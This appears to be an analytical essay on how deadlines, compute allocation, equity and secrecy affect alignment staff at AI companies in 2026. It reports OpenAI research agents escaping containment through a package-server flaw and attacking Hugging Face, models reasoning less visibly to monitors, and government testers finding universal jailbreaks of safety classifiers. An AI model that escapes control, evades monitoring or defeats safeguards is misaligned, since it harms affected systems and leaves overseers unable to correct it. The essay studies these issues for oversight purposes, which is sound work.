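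Robinson wants the leading companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with redundant layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. OpenAI's research systems fell short of that standard in July, when a flaw in a shared package server let the agents out and staff noticed suspicious activity only 11 days later. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, or of helping the financial system to grow without collapsing. He was in charge of the company's safety reports and so was well placed to meet such specialists, though he could have overlooked someone, given its size. If any worked there, they apparently had little to do with those reports.

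Robinson thinks better safety practice would not solve alignment. He told The Ezra Klein Show that alignment is a science problem rather than a matter of resources or effort, because "we don't know how" to do it. Current tests cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely after release. He therefore wants new science on how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching, and he wants it before companies build significantly more capable systems.

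Extra time alone may not solve the problem for alignment researchers, because they may have no test that would settle how a model will behave. An aircraft engineer, by comparison, can use an extra month to run tests that she knows to be informative. Layers of protection would still help, since they limit the damage from a model whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". This concession about his own company is more credible than the same criticism would be from a rival or a campaigner. He wrote that organisational practices that had worked for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents, and that every developer needed to improve. He also vouched for Robinson as a sober and collaborative person who had not arrived with fixed opinions about human extinction.

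Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, said he regretted helping to popularise the term "iterative deployment", because companies had used it to justify shipping models with flaws they already knew about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the method had been "a massive success", and that if models are now too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned that through iterative deployment. Brundage then agreed that experience with real users is valuable and narrowed his complaint to the "license to sloppiness". The remaining dispute is whether a given release teaches the company anything it could not have learned beforehand. If Florida is right, GPT-4o is a difficult example for roon's argument, because an extra month of testing might have revealed some of the faults without exposing users to them.

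Thezvi thinks Robinson asks for too little, because the companies needed such a safety culture six months ago and it would not be enough for systems more intelligent than people. According to The News International, OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That does not address whether the sprints leave enough time to use them.

### California's allegations about OpenAI's culture

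On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar criticism in a lawsuit. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety and accountability, and that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable consequence. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

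The complaint also accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The difference matters for alignment staff. If managers ignored a warning, someone had raised it and was overruled, whereas if everyone missed the signs, the company had too few people watching or poor tools, and deadlines may have played no part.

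California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation.

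OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cited OpenAI's published reports on the attack and its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. In the complaint's opening paragraphs, the state infers a bad culture largely from bad outcomes, but ignorance can also cause bad outcomes. The case may produce better evidence, because a court can make OpenAI hand over internal messages that would show whether staff asked for more time and who refused.

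### Competition for computing power

Alignment researchers run their experiments on the same scarce chips that their company uses to train new models and serve customers. Executives can therefore restrict alignment research by not allocating chips to it, even if they never reject a proposal.

In July 2023 OpenAI tried to settle its Superalignment team's share of computing power in advance, promising to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over the next four years. The promise covered only what the company had secured by that date, though many people have since described it as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. As OpenAI bought more chips, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total, falling to 10 per cent if capacity doubled. The announcement also left open how much of it the team would receive in any one year.

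Jan Leike resigned ten months later. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety culture had "taken a backseat" to products. Transformer noted at the time that Leike also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", though he did not say how much it had received.

Four days after Leike published these complaints, Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never kept the promise. According to the article, OpenAI set computing budgets at quarterly meetings, and researchers could request extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, between meetings. OpenAI routinely refused Superalignment's requests for it. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the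 decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Fortune.

*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* puts the team's share of computing capacity at between one and two per cent, often on the oldest hardware. The summary does not make clear whether this is a share of OpenAI's capacity in July 2023 or at a later date. Either way, it falls short of the promised 20 per cent of the 2023 total. For two per cent of a later total to equal that amount, OpenAI's capacity would have had to grow tenfold while the team existed, and for one per cent, twentyfold.

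OpenAI very probably did not keep its promise of computing power, though the exact share the team received is uncertain without the company's own figures. The promise ran for four years, so OpenAI could have planned to deliver most of the computing power towards the end, but that is hard to reconcile with the refused requests and the team's closure before the end of the first year. The team still published work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell which experiments it had to give up.

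This case is the best evidence for any of the pressures because Leike's complaint, the reporting on the refusals and the later estimate are all consistent. It also shows that a public promise gives a research team little security if the executives who made it control the quarterly budget.

### Pay and equity

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which usually vests, meaning that employees gain full ownership of it over time. For many OpenAI employees, vested equity has made up most of their pay. The sums at stake have grown quickly. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

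A safety reviewer who holds equity in the company gains if a successful launch raises its value, and may lose if her objection delays the launch. Equity also makes leaving expensive for anyone whose shares have not vested.

Some people have given up equity when leaving AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, told Axios that staff shares began to vest only after six months. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, which at the time asked leavers to sign a non-disparagement clause.

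These cases show what people can lose by speaking out, but not how many kept quiet for the money or judged a model too kindly because of it. Equity can also reduce this pressure, because a researcher whose shares have vested and who has sold some of them can afford to resign.

A company's need for revenue can also make its promises harder to keep. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said that it would label them and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig feared that OpenAI would not keep these promises once it depended on the revenue. Her concern was the treatment of users rather than alignment, but alignment staff rely on similar promises.

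### Dependence on the employer

An alignment researcher who resigns immediately loses access to unreleased models, training records and large numbers of chips. Few other employers can offer these, and those that can are mostly direct competitors. John Schulman and Coxon both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Such a move does little to address a researcher's objection to the race between AI developers.

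While she stays, her employer also controls her promotion, her choice of projects and much of her standing in a small field. It can dismiss her, as OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for reasons that remain in dispute. Under these conditions, people may tone down what they say in public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes a post in which Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

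Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Tech Brew quotes him on constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma did not say exactly why he was leaving, so his letter is evidence that a senior staff member felt pressure, but it does not identify the source of that pressure.

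Evan Hubinger is a counterexample. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger was working at Anthropic at the time, but he was a senior and well-known researcher, and a new recruit might reasonably hesitate to do the same.

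### The belief that a rival would do worse

A researcher who expects a less careful company to win the race has a reason to see every delay at her own company as dangerous. The more seriously she takes the danger, the stronger this reason becomes. She may then support a hurried launch because she cares about safety, even if no manager pressures her.

Coxon resigned largely over this belief. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, making models more capable rather than aligning them. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, adding that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

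Asked for particulars, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint. He worried that, as the race tightened, people under pressure would "have to cut corners" or leave out steps in the oversight process. He also thought that people used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. His testimony is therefore useful evidence of what his colleagues believed, but his claims about what they will do are a forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI earlier, also called the race a risky gamble.

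The belief may well be correct. If Anthropic slowed down alone and OpenAI didn't, the most capable models would come from OpenAI, and Anthropic's caution would have achieved little. But staff at OpenAI can reason the same way about Google or a Chinese developer, so each company can use the others to justify its haste. Coxon concluded that the companies had to coordinate, possibly on a temporary pause in making models more capable. *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also argued that decisions about safety should not remain inside the companies.

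Anthropic said around this time that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Thezvi thinks its technical staff have a stronger sense of responsibility than those of other laboratories. But he also reports conversations with people there who expect to muddle through because they think they run things better than their rivals, a confidence that makes the race feel safer than it is.

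### Training pauses as evidence of priorities

OpenAI made several decisions in 2026 that put other concerns ahead of speed. It announced in August that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It also notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International, and promised to invest "significantly more" in catching misaligned behaviour quickly. Pausing training or moving staff from research to security work delays a company's next model and gives its rivals time to catch up.

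OpenAI's leaders made all of these decisions under the scrutiny that followed the attack on Hugging Face. The pauses show that they will stop work after a public failure of containment, but not whether they would stop because an alignment researcher wanted another month.

The September pause is nevertheless better evidence than the August one. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company before anyone reacted. In September, the monitoring system quickly caught a model on the live internet, and OpenAI still paused training. The company had evidently become more willing to interrupt its work over smaller incidents. If that lasts, Bonta's claim about its culture will be harder to defend.

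### Those who leave and those who stay

Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint, but colleagues who disagreed with him and kept working had no comparable audience. Most of the evidence about pressure on staff comes from people who resigned, who are likely to be more worried or angrier than the average employee. A person who has just given up a well-paid job also has a reason to describe the decision as necessary.

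Lists of departures have a similar weakness. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight people besides Leike and Sutskever who had left OpenAI, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Such a list does not give a rate of departure, which would require knowing how many people worked on safety at the start and how many leave other teams. Nor does it separate those who left in protest from those who found a better job.

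Alignment staff who stay are not necessarily content. They have unvested shares, projects they want to finish and managers to please. They may also have won arguments that nobody outside hears about, since a researcher who persuades her managers to delay a launch has no reason to resign. The public record therefore probably leaves out private successes as well as private complaints.

The most useful witnesses are people who spoke while they still had something to lose. Achiam and Hubinger both agreed with a departing colleague's central criticism, while roon defended his company's method. Three people are far too few to represent the staff, but Achiam and Hubinger's agreement makes it difficult to dismiss Robinson and Coxon as merely disgruntled.

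### The argument for staying inside

Many people who fear advanced AI work for the companies that build it, and they have a serious argument for doing so. For an alignment researcher it runs roughly as follows:

1. The company will go on building more capable models whether or not she works there.
2. She can reduce the danger more from inside, because the models, the records and the computers are there.
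3. If she left, the company would replace her with someone less able or less worried, or with nobody.
4. Managers take some account of what she wants, partly because they fear losing people like her.
5. Her work reduces the danger by more than it adds to it by making the company's models more useful and its reputation better.
6. She would notice if any of this stopped being true, and would then leave.

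If all six claims hold, she should stay. She may not need the claim about influence, because good technical work could be worth doing even if her managers ignore her advice. The argument is much weaker for a pretraining researcher such as Coxon, because his work directly makes the models more capable.

A large group of staff acting together can change a company's decisions, although a single researcher can reasonably assume that the company will carry on without her. After OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, and he was back within five days. This is the clearest case of staff pressure changing a decision at a large AI programme. However, the staff were supporting a chief executive whom directors had reportedly accused of misleading the board, and Leike and Kokotajlo appear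 not to have signed. Alignment staff are a small minority, so they can expect this kind of power only when colleagues in other teams agree with them.

Inside access helps people who study unreleased models more than it helps people who work on policy. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI because she thought she could do more from outside to get protective policies adopted, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team when the team's leaders left, which supports the fear that nobody would take over from staff who leave. However, the leaders had not managed to get the team its computers while they were there.

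Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the strongest case that staff can influence their companies. He argues that many people in these companies want to do the right thing, and that managers worry that recruitment will suffer if staff come to see the company as the villain. He therefore thinks loud objections, resignations and publicity have achieved a good deal for modest effort. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses in 2024 after Kokotajlo refused to sign one and the press covered the story. Researchers' warnings about GPT-6.1 Astra contributed to its cancellation.

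Wiblin's own recent example is more mixed. Anthropic had circulated a draft federal law under which only the US Commerce Secretary, through a single court in Washington, could have a training run halted, and each order would lapse after 45 days. After fierce criticism, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Wiblin says the announced changes would still not let a state stop a dangerous training run. Much of the criticism came from outside the company, partly because Anthropic had promoted the draft in private, so most of its own staff could not object to it.

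According to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, which quotes the New Yorker, Amodei, then a senior employee of OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft. The first was a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed it, under certain conditions, to stop competing with a safer project and help it. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, which he thought made the clause ineffective. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, and now says he does not remember this. If that account is right, even a senior insider with an explicit agreement could not protect what mattered most to him. Amodei later left and helped found Anthropic, which became another competitor in the race, so leaving can also add to the danger.

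Staff have generally had the most success when a concession required little of the company or when refusing would have embarrassed it publicly. Judging from Leike's experience and Florida's allegations, they have had less success with objections that would have taken chips or time away from products. Staff have not yet ended the race between the companies.

It is harder to establish whether a researcher's work does more good than harm. A method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it easier to sell, and a thorough safety report can reassure customers about a launch that the report's author thinks is unwise. Robinson oversaw 12 such reports before he decided that the underlying practice was inadequate. His case is also relevant to the assumption that people will notice when they should leave. Pay, standing and loyalty all make this harder to notice, and they grow with each year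 of service. A researcher can protect herself to some extent by writing down in advance what would make her leave and giving the list to someone outside the company.

Finding out whether staying works in general would require company records showing how often safety staff asked for more time or computing power, how often they got it, and whether the answer depended on what a rival was about to release. Cases from periods without public scrutiny would be the most useful. It would also help to know what happened to the people who objected. If they were still there two years later with larger budgets, that would be good evidence that staying works, and if most had left or moved to other work, it would be evidence against.

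## What is kept secret, from whom and why

AI companies publish little about their internal arguments, and any records of them are kept inside the companies. Companies withhold information for several reasons but tend to call all of it confidential. The reasons differ in what harm a leak would do and who would have to learn the secret for that harm to occur.

### Five reasons for secrecy

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential. For an AI developer, this includes a model's architecture (how its layers are arranged and how information passes between them), its training methods and the amount of computing power used to build it. A rival that learned of a cheaper design could copy it without paying for the failed experiments that led to it. OpenAI's designs are among its most closely guarded secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats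 that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

Rivals can also learn from a model on sale through distillation, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that American companies have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models and copying the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. A company therefore has a commercial reason to hide this reasoning from customers, even though its own alignment staff need to read it.

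One purpose of secrecy is to prevent theft of the model itself. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without understanding how its makers built it. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, note that a leading training run costs close to $1 billion and needs chips that export controls aim to keep from America's adversaries, so a hostile state might prefer to steal a model. Unreleased models are the most valuable target, because a thief who waits for the public release is months behind. Companies have lost control of secrets before. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

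Companies withhold some information because it would help people do harm, even if releasing it would not hurt the company. Examples are detailed results from tests on biological weapons and working methods for bypassing a model's filters. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe how OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the automatic filters that block misuse. The testers found universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Publishing the jailbreaks before then would have given them to the people the filters are meant to stop. However, this reason for secrecy applies to only a small part of alignment research. Charnock and colleagues note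 that details of a monitor or filter can expose its weak points, but an account of how a company trains a model to behave well generally does not.

Incidents, poor test results and internal objections can expose a company to lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The company bears most of this harm, and outsiders may be better off if they know. Some legal secrecy protects other people, as with customers' data. Anthropic says it does not publish everything about its safety work because malicious actors could use some of the information and some of it is commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic did not mention embarrassment, which companies are unlikely to give as a reason. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to publish results that point to weak safeguards. They also warn that pressure to publish could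 discourage a company from examining itself closely, since it might then have to report what it found.

Test material needs protection because developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test can end up in a later model's training data. If the model then recognises the test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Anthropic found a related effect in an early version of Claude 4, which sometimes brought up Jones Foods, a chicken company that Anthropic's researchers had invented for published experiments on deceptive models. Researchers can add a canary string, a line of text that marks a document for exclusion from training data. This works only if every developer excludes marked documents, and it does not cover discussions of the test that omit the string.

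Keeping a test off the internet may not keep it secret from models, because those deployed internally might come across it in the company's own messages or code. Charnock and colleagues list both misaligned models and human adversaries among those who could use details of safeguards to evade them.

### Four audiences

A company can keep information from four groups. The first is employees on other teams who could use it in their work, such as an alignment researcher who has to monitor a model that others designed. The second is the whole company, including employees who have no practical use for the information. The third is trusted outsiders, such as evaluators and regulators, who receive information under agreed conditions. The fourth is the public, which includes customers and journalists, but also rivals, spies and anyone who collects text to train models.

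The table gives the strength of each reason for each audience.

| Harm to prevent | Typical secrets | Colleagues on other teams | Whole company | Trusted outsider | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a trade secret | Architecture, training method, use of unreleased models | Weak where their work depends on it | Fairly strong, since any employee may join a rival | Moderate, since an evaluator may work with several rivals | Strong |
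| Theft of a model | Weights, details of defences | Strong for copying the weights, weak for using the model | Strong | Strong for copying the weights, weak for supervised use | Strong |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge | Detailed weapons tests, ways round filters | Strong, unless they work on that danger | Strong | Weak for specialists who test for it | Strong for details, weak for the overall finding |
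| Legal or reputational damage | Incidents, poor test results, objections | Weak, since they may have to repair the fault | Weak, except for personal data and legal advice | Weak, except for personal data and legal advice | Strong for the company, but often against the public's interest |
| Leakage of test material | Questions and scenarios | Weak if they keep it out of training data | Moderate, since internal models may read shared files | Weak | Strong for the test, weak for the score |

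A good reason to withhold information from the public often doesn't justify withholding it from a colleague or an evaluator. For example, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) and published a version with some passages removed. In an earlier review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR found that the company's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. The information Anthropic shared privately included how much effective computing power had grown from one model to the next. This figure would interest a rival, but it also helps a reviewer judge whether a new model is likely to resemble its predecessors.

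Marked redactions show readers that something is missing, but a report can also rely on evidence that never appears in it. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions on which Anthropic wanted comments, but it relied heavily on internal test suites, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers got only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of the evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out.

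Sharing a secret with an outsider also creates another place from which it can leak. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### Compartmentalisation inside companies

Compartmentalisation means giving each employee only the information the company judges necessary for their task. State programmes can do this through legal classification, while companies use employment contracts and computer permissions.

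The best-known account concerns OpenAI and comes from a July 2025 Financial Times article that cited unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* both relay that article, so they do not independently confirm it. In a document on its security for partner countries, OpenAI confirms more generally that it invests in protection against insider threats.

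Managers first declare a project restricted, then list the people who are "read in", meaning cleared to know about it. OpenAI reportedly called this restriction "tenting" and used it for o1, its first reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry. The restriction covers conversation as well as files. According to The Decoder, staff working on o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who also had clearance. One person told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but that OpenAI later gave people access to only the projects they needed. Under the earlier arrangement, an alignment researcher who needed one fact about a tented model would have had difficulty getting it, because they would have needed clearance for the whole project.

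Technical barriers enforce the list. SiliconANGLE mentions fingerprint scans at sensitive laboratories, systems that block internet connections unless someone approves them, and equipment with no connection to outside networks. These measures guard against several of the harms at once. A fingerprint scan can stop a spy from reaching the weights and an uncleared employee from learning the design, but the company still has to decide which employees to let through.

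METR handles secrets from several rival developers. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff use the name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating the model can run it or see its output, and they work in a separate, secret copy of METR's code. Staff also learn not to deny having access to a model, because if they denied it in some cases, their silence in others would suggest that they had access.

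Access logs record who opened what. At METR, most systems send their logs to a central tool that looks for signs of stolen accounts and unauthorised access to data. METR also reviews permissions periodically, because people can keep access after their work changes. Logs can help establish who could have leaked a document, but they do not capture a conversation over lunch or a message from a private phone.

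If information gets out, the company may open a leak investigation. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" to analyse unusual activity, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. Hindustan Times describes an investigation at the company in 2026. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks an OpenAI official announced an internal inquiry into the leak. Security staff called employees into meetings, asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, and wanted to see their messages to an outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three, who deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

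Under a rule Anthropic announced in October 2026, its staff may talk to a six-person METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, Infobae reports, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Tenting closes information to anyone who is not on the list, whereas this rule lets staff share anything outside the three exceptions, so an employee who is unsure has a fairly short list to check. However, the rule applies to one outside team and does not cover which projects Anthropic's own staff may see.

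According to Delaney and Acharya, Google claims in its public model card for Gemini 2.5 that its protection against theft is in line with the second of five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined in 2024. The first level is enough to deter hobby hackers, and the fifth should withstand the world's most capable attackers. The levels describe how strong an attack the defences can resist, not how freely alignment staff at Google can learn about other teams' work.

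### How far internal models run ahead

Companies keep their internal deployment of AI models partly secret. Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each stay inside the company for months before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition and that it did not plan to release for months. Some systems never go on sale, such as the internal coding assistant, trained on company data, that Google's engineers use.

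"Months" is a rough measure of the gap between internal use and public release, because companies often don't disclose when staff began using a model. The gap also varies with what a company does before release. Much of the time goes to testing and repair, which outsiders should welcome. But if a model speeds up research, its owner also has a reason to keep it from competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported its staff were on average four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Delaney and Acharya expect the gap to widen as models become more useful for building their successors. The need for revenue gives companies a reason to release sooner, since they earn nothing from customers on a model they use only internally.

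A long gap matters because many safety checks have traditionally come just before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that developers should at least test for dangerous capabilities before a model is widely used inside the company. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, setting aside 24 hours for alignment stress-testing before making the model widely available to staff. This gave reviewers a chance to object before colleagues came to depend on the model, though a day is very little time to search for unknown faults.

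### Proposals for disclosure

Charnock and colleagues make one of the most specific proposals about what developers should reveal. Their proposal covers any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that writes training data for its successor.

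They want developers to disclose four kinds of information:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models they use.
- **Use:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
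- **Safeguards:** what monitoring exists, whether anyone has tried to defeat it, and how the models score for misalignment and monitorability.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company prohibits, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

Each kind of disclosure carries a risk. Reporting a sudden rise in computing for internal use could reveal a company's strategy and push its rivals to go faster. Describing how models help with training could give away the method, and details of a monitor could help someone evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a general summary for the public and a fuller private report for regulators or evaluators such as METR, after every significant change and at least every 90 days. They prefer regular reports to a chapter in each system card because models may do research for months without contributing to a particular product.

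The paper prioritises four questions for a company that will not answer everything: what behaviour it monitors for and how it plans to respond, in what ways its internal models are more capable than its public ones, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to the training process human experts review. The answers would reveal little about architecture, so a company could not easily cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse.

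California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law does not specify which facts about internal deployment they must disclose.

The proposal's main weakness is verification. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators can later use the written reports as evidence. That is too optimistic for matters that only insiders can observe, since a false statement does little harm to a company until someone finds contrary evidence. The proposal would also let companies decide, for now, what to publish and what to report privately, so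 a company could describe an embarrassing fact as commercially sensitive.

### A design that hides reasoning

Recurrent depth, which reportedly lets GPT-6 Astra do more of its reasoning without writing it down, is both a trade secret and a safety matter. Kahn cites studies in which models with this design matched ordinary ones while using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Astra's reduction may differ, since OpenAI's researchers say they limited their use of the technique. Models that write down less of their reasoning can also be harder to distil, so the design helps protect other trade secrets.

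The same feature makes supervision harder. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs is far less effective than monitoring its chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped METR analyse the records of the July attack, said a lack of chain-of-thought transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

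The risk of losing a trade secret is a good reason not to publish the full design. The risks of spreading dangerous knowledge or leaking a test are much weaker reasons, because the design is neither instructions for a weapon nor a test that a later model could learn to recognise. Concern for reputation is harder to rule out, because safety experts criticised OpenAI as soon as The Information's report appeared. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

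Most employees can do their jobs without knowing the model's design, but alignment staff who monitor the model need the design to judge how much reasoning it can do unseen, preferably before the company commits to building it. The public needs to know how readable the model's reasoning is, and a company can report that without publishing the design. OpenAI did so when it reported Astra's reduced monitorability, and again when Jakub Pachocki compared the depth of Astra's computation with GPT-4's, though the public cannot check either statement.

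A trusted outsider could check them only with access to the information that companies most want to protect. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that this conflict had caused disputes and redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR because it thinks such information is especially likely to leak. METR can still run the models and test how informative their written reasoning is, but without knowing the architecture it cannot directly confirm how much a model could work out between one token and the next. That would matter if a model wrote out its reasoning fully in tests but less fully at other times.

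A company could tell an evaluator the greatest number of layer-steps its model can take per token and how far that number has risen since the previous model, show enough code to confirm both, and keep the rest of the design secret. Daniel Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, and said that it would need "thoughtful technical specifications". A limit on unseen computation could be one of them. Such a limit would also address the concern of several experts Kahn cites, who worry less about Astra than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further. Developers would be more likely to accept the limit if someone they trusted could inspect their competitors' designs.

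## What secrecy does to safety research

A company can have sound reasons for keeping something confidential and still slow down the research that would make its models safer. The argument that secrecy does harm safety research has five premises:

1. Outsiders study older models than the ones companies use internally, so their results may already be out of date.
2. Researchers repeat work that another team has finished but not published, and some findings disappear altogether.
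3. Errors survive because nobody outside the company can check the work.
4. Companies hold back results that would embarrass them, so the published record looks better than the facts.
5. Developers cannot learn from failures that their rivals conceal.

If all five claims are true, secrecy makes alignment research slower and its results less reliable. The evidence is strongest for the claim about outdated models and weakest for the claim about how much work researchers repeat.

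### Outdated models

Most outside researchers can test only the models that companies sell. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that a leading capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is publicly announced. GPT-4 fits this range, since OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing it.

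A delay of a few months matters if models change quickly in ways that affect their safety. The 2026 controllability scores suggest that they can, since a researcher who relied on March's reassuring result would have been badly wrong about OpenAI's flagship six months later. Other research stays accurate for longer. Outsiders can also repeat a test once a model goes on sale, but they can't do so with a model that stays inside the company.

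Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, after 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other firms or non-profits.

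The interviewers also asked whether companies would release a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep it internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company's culture or government intervention.

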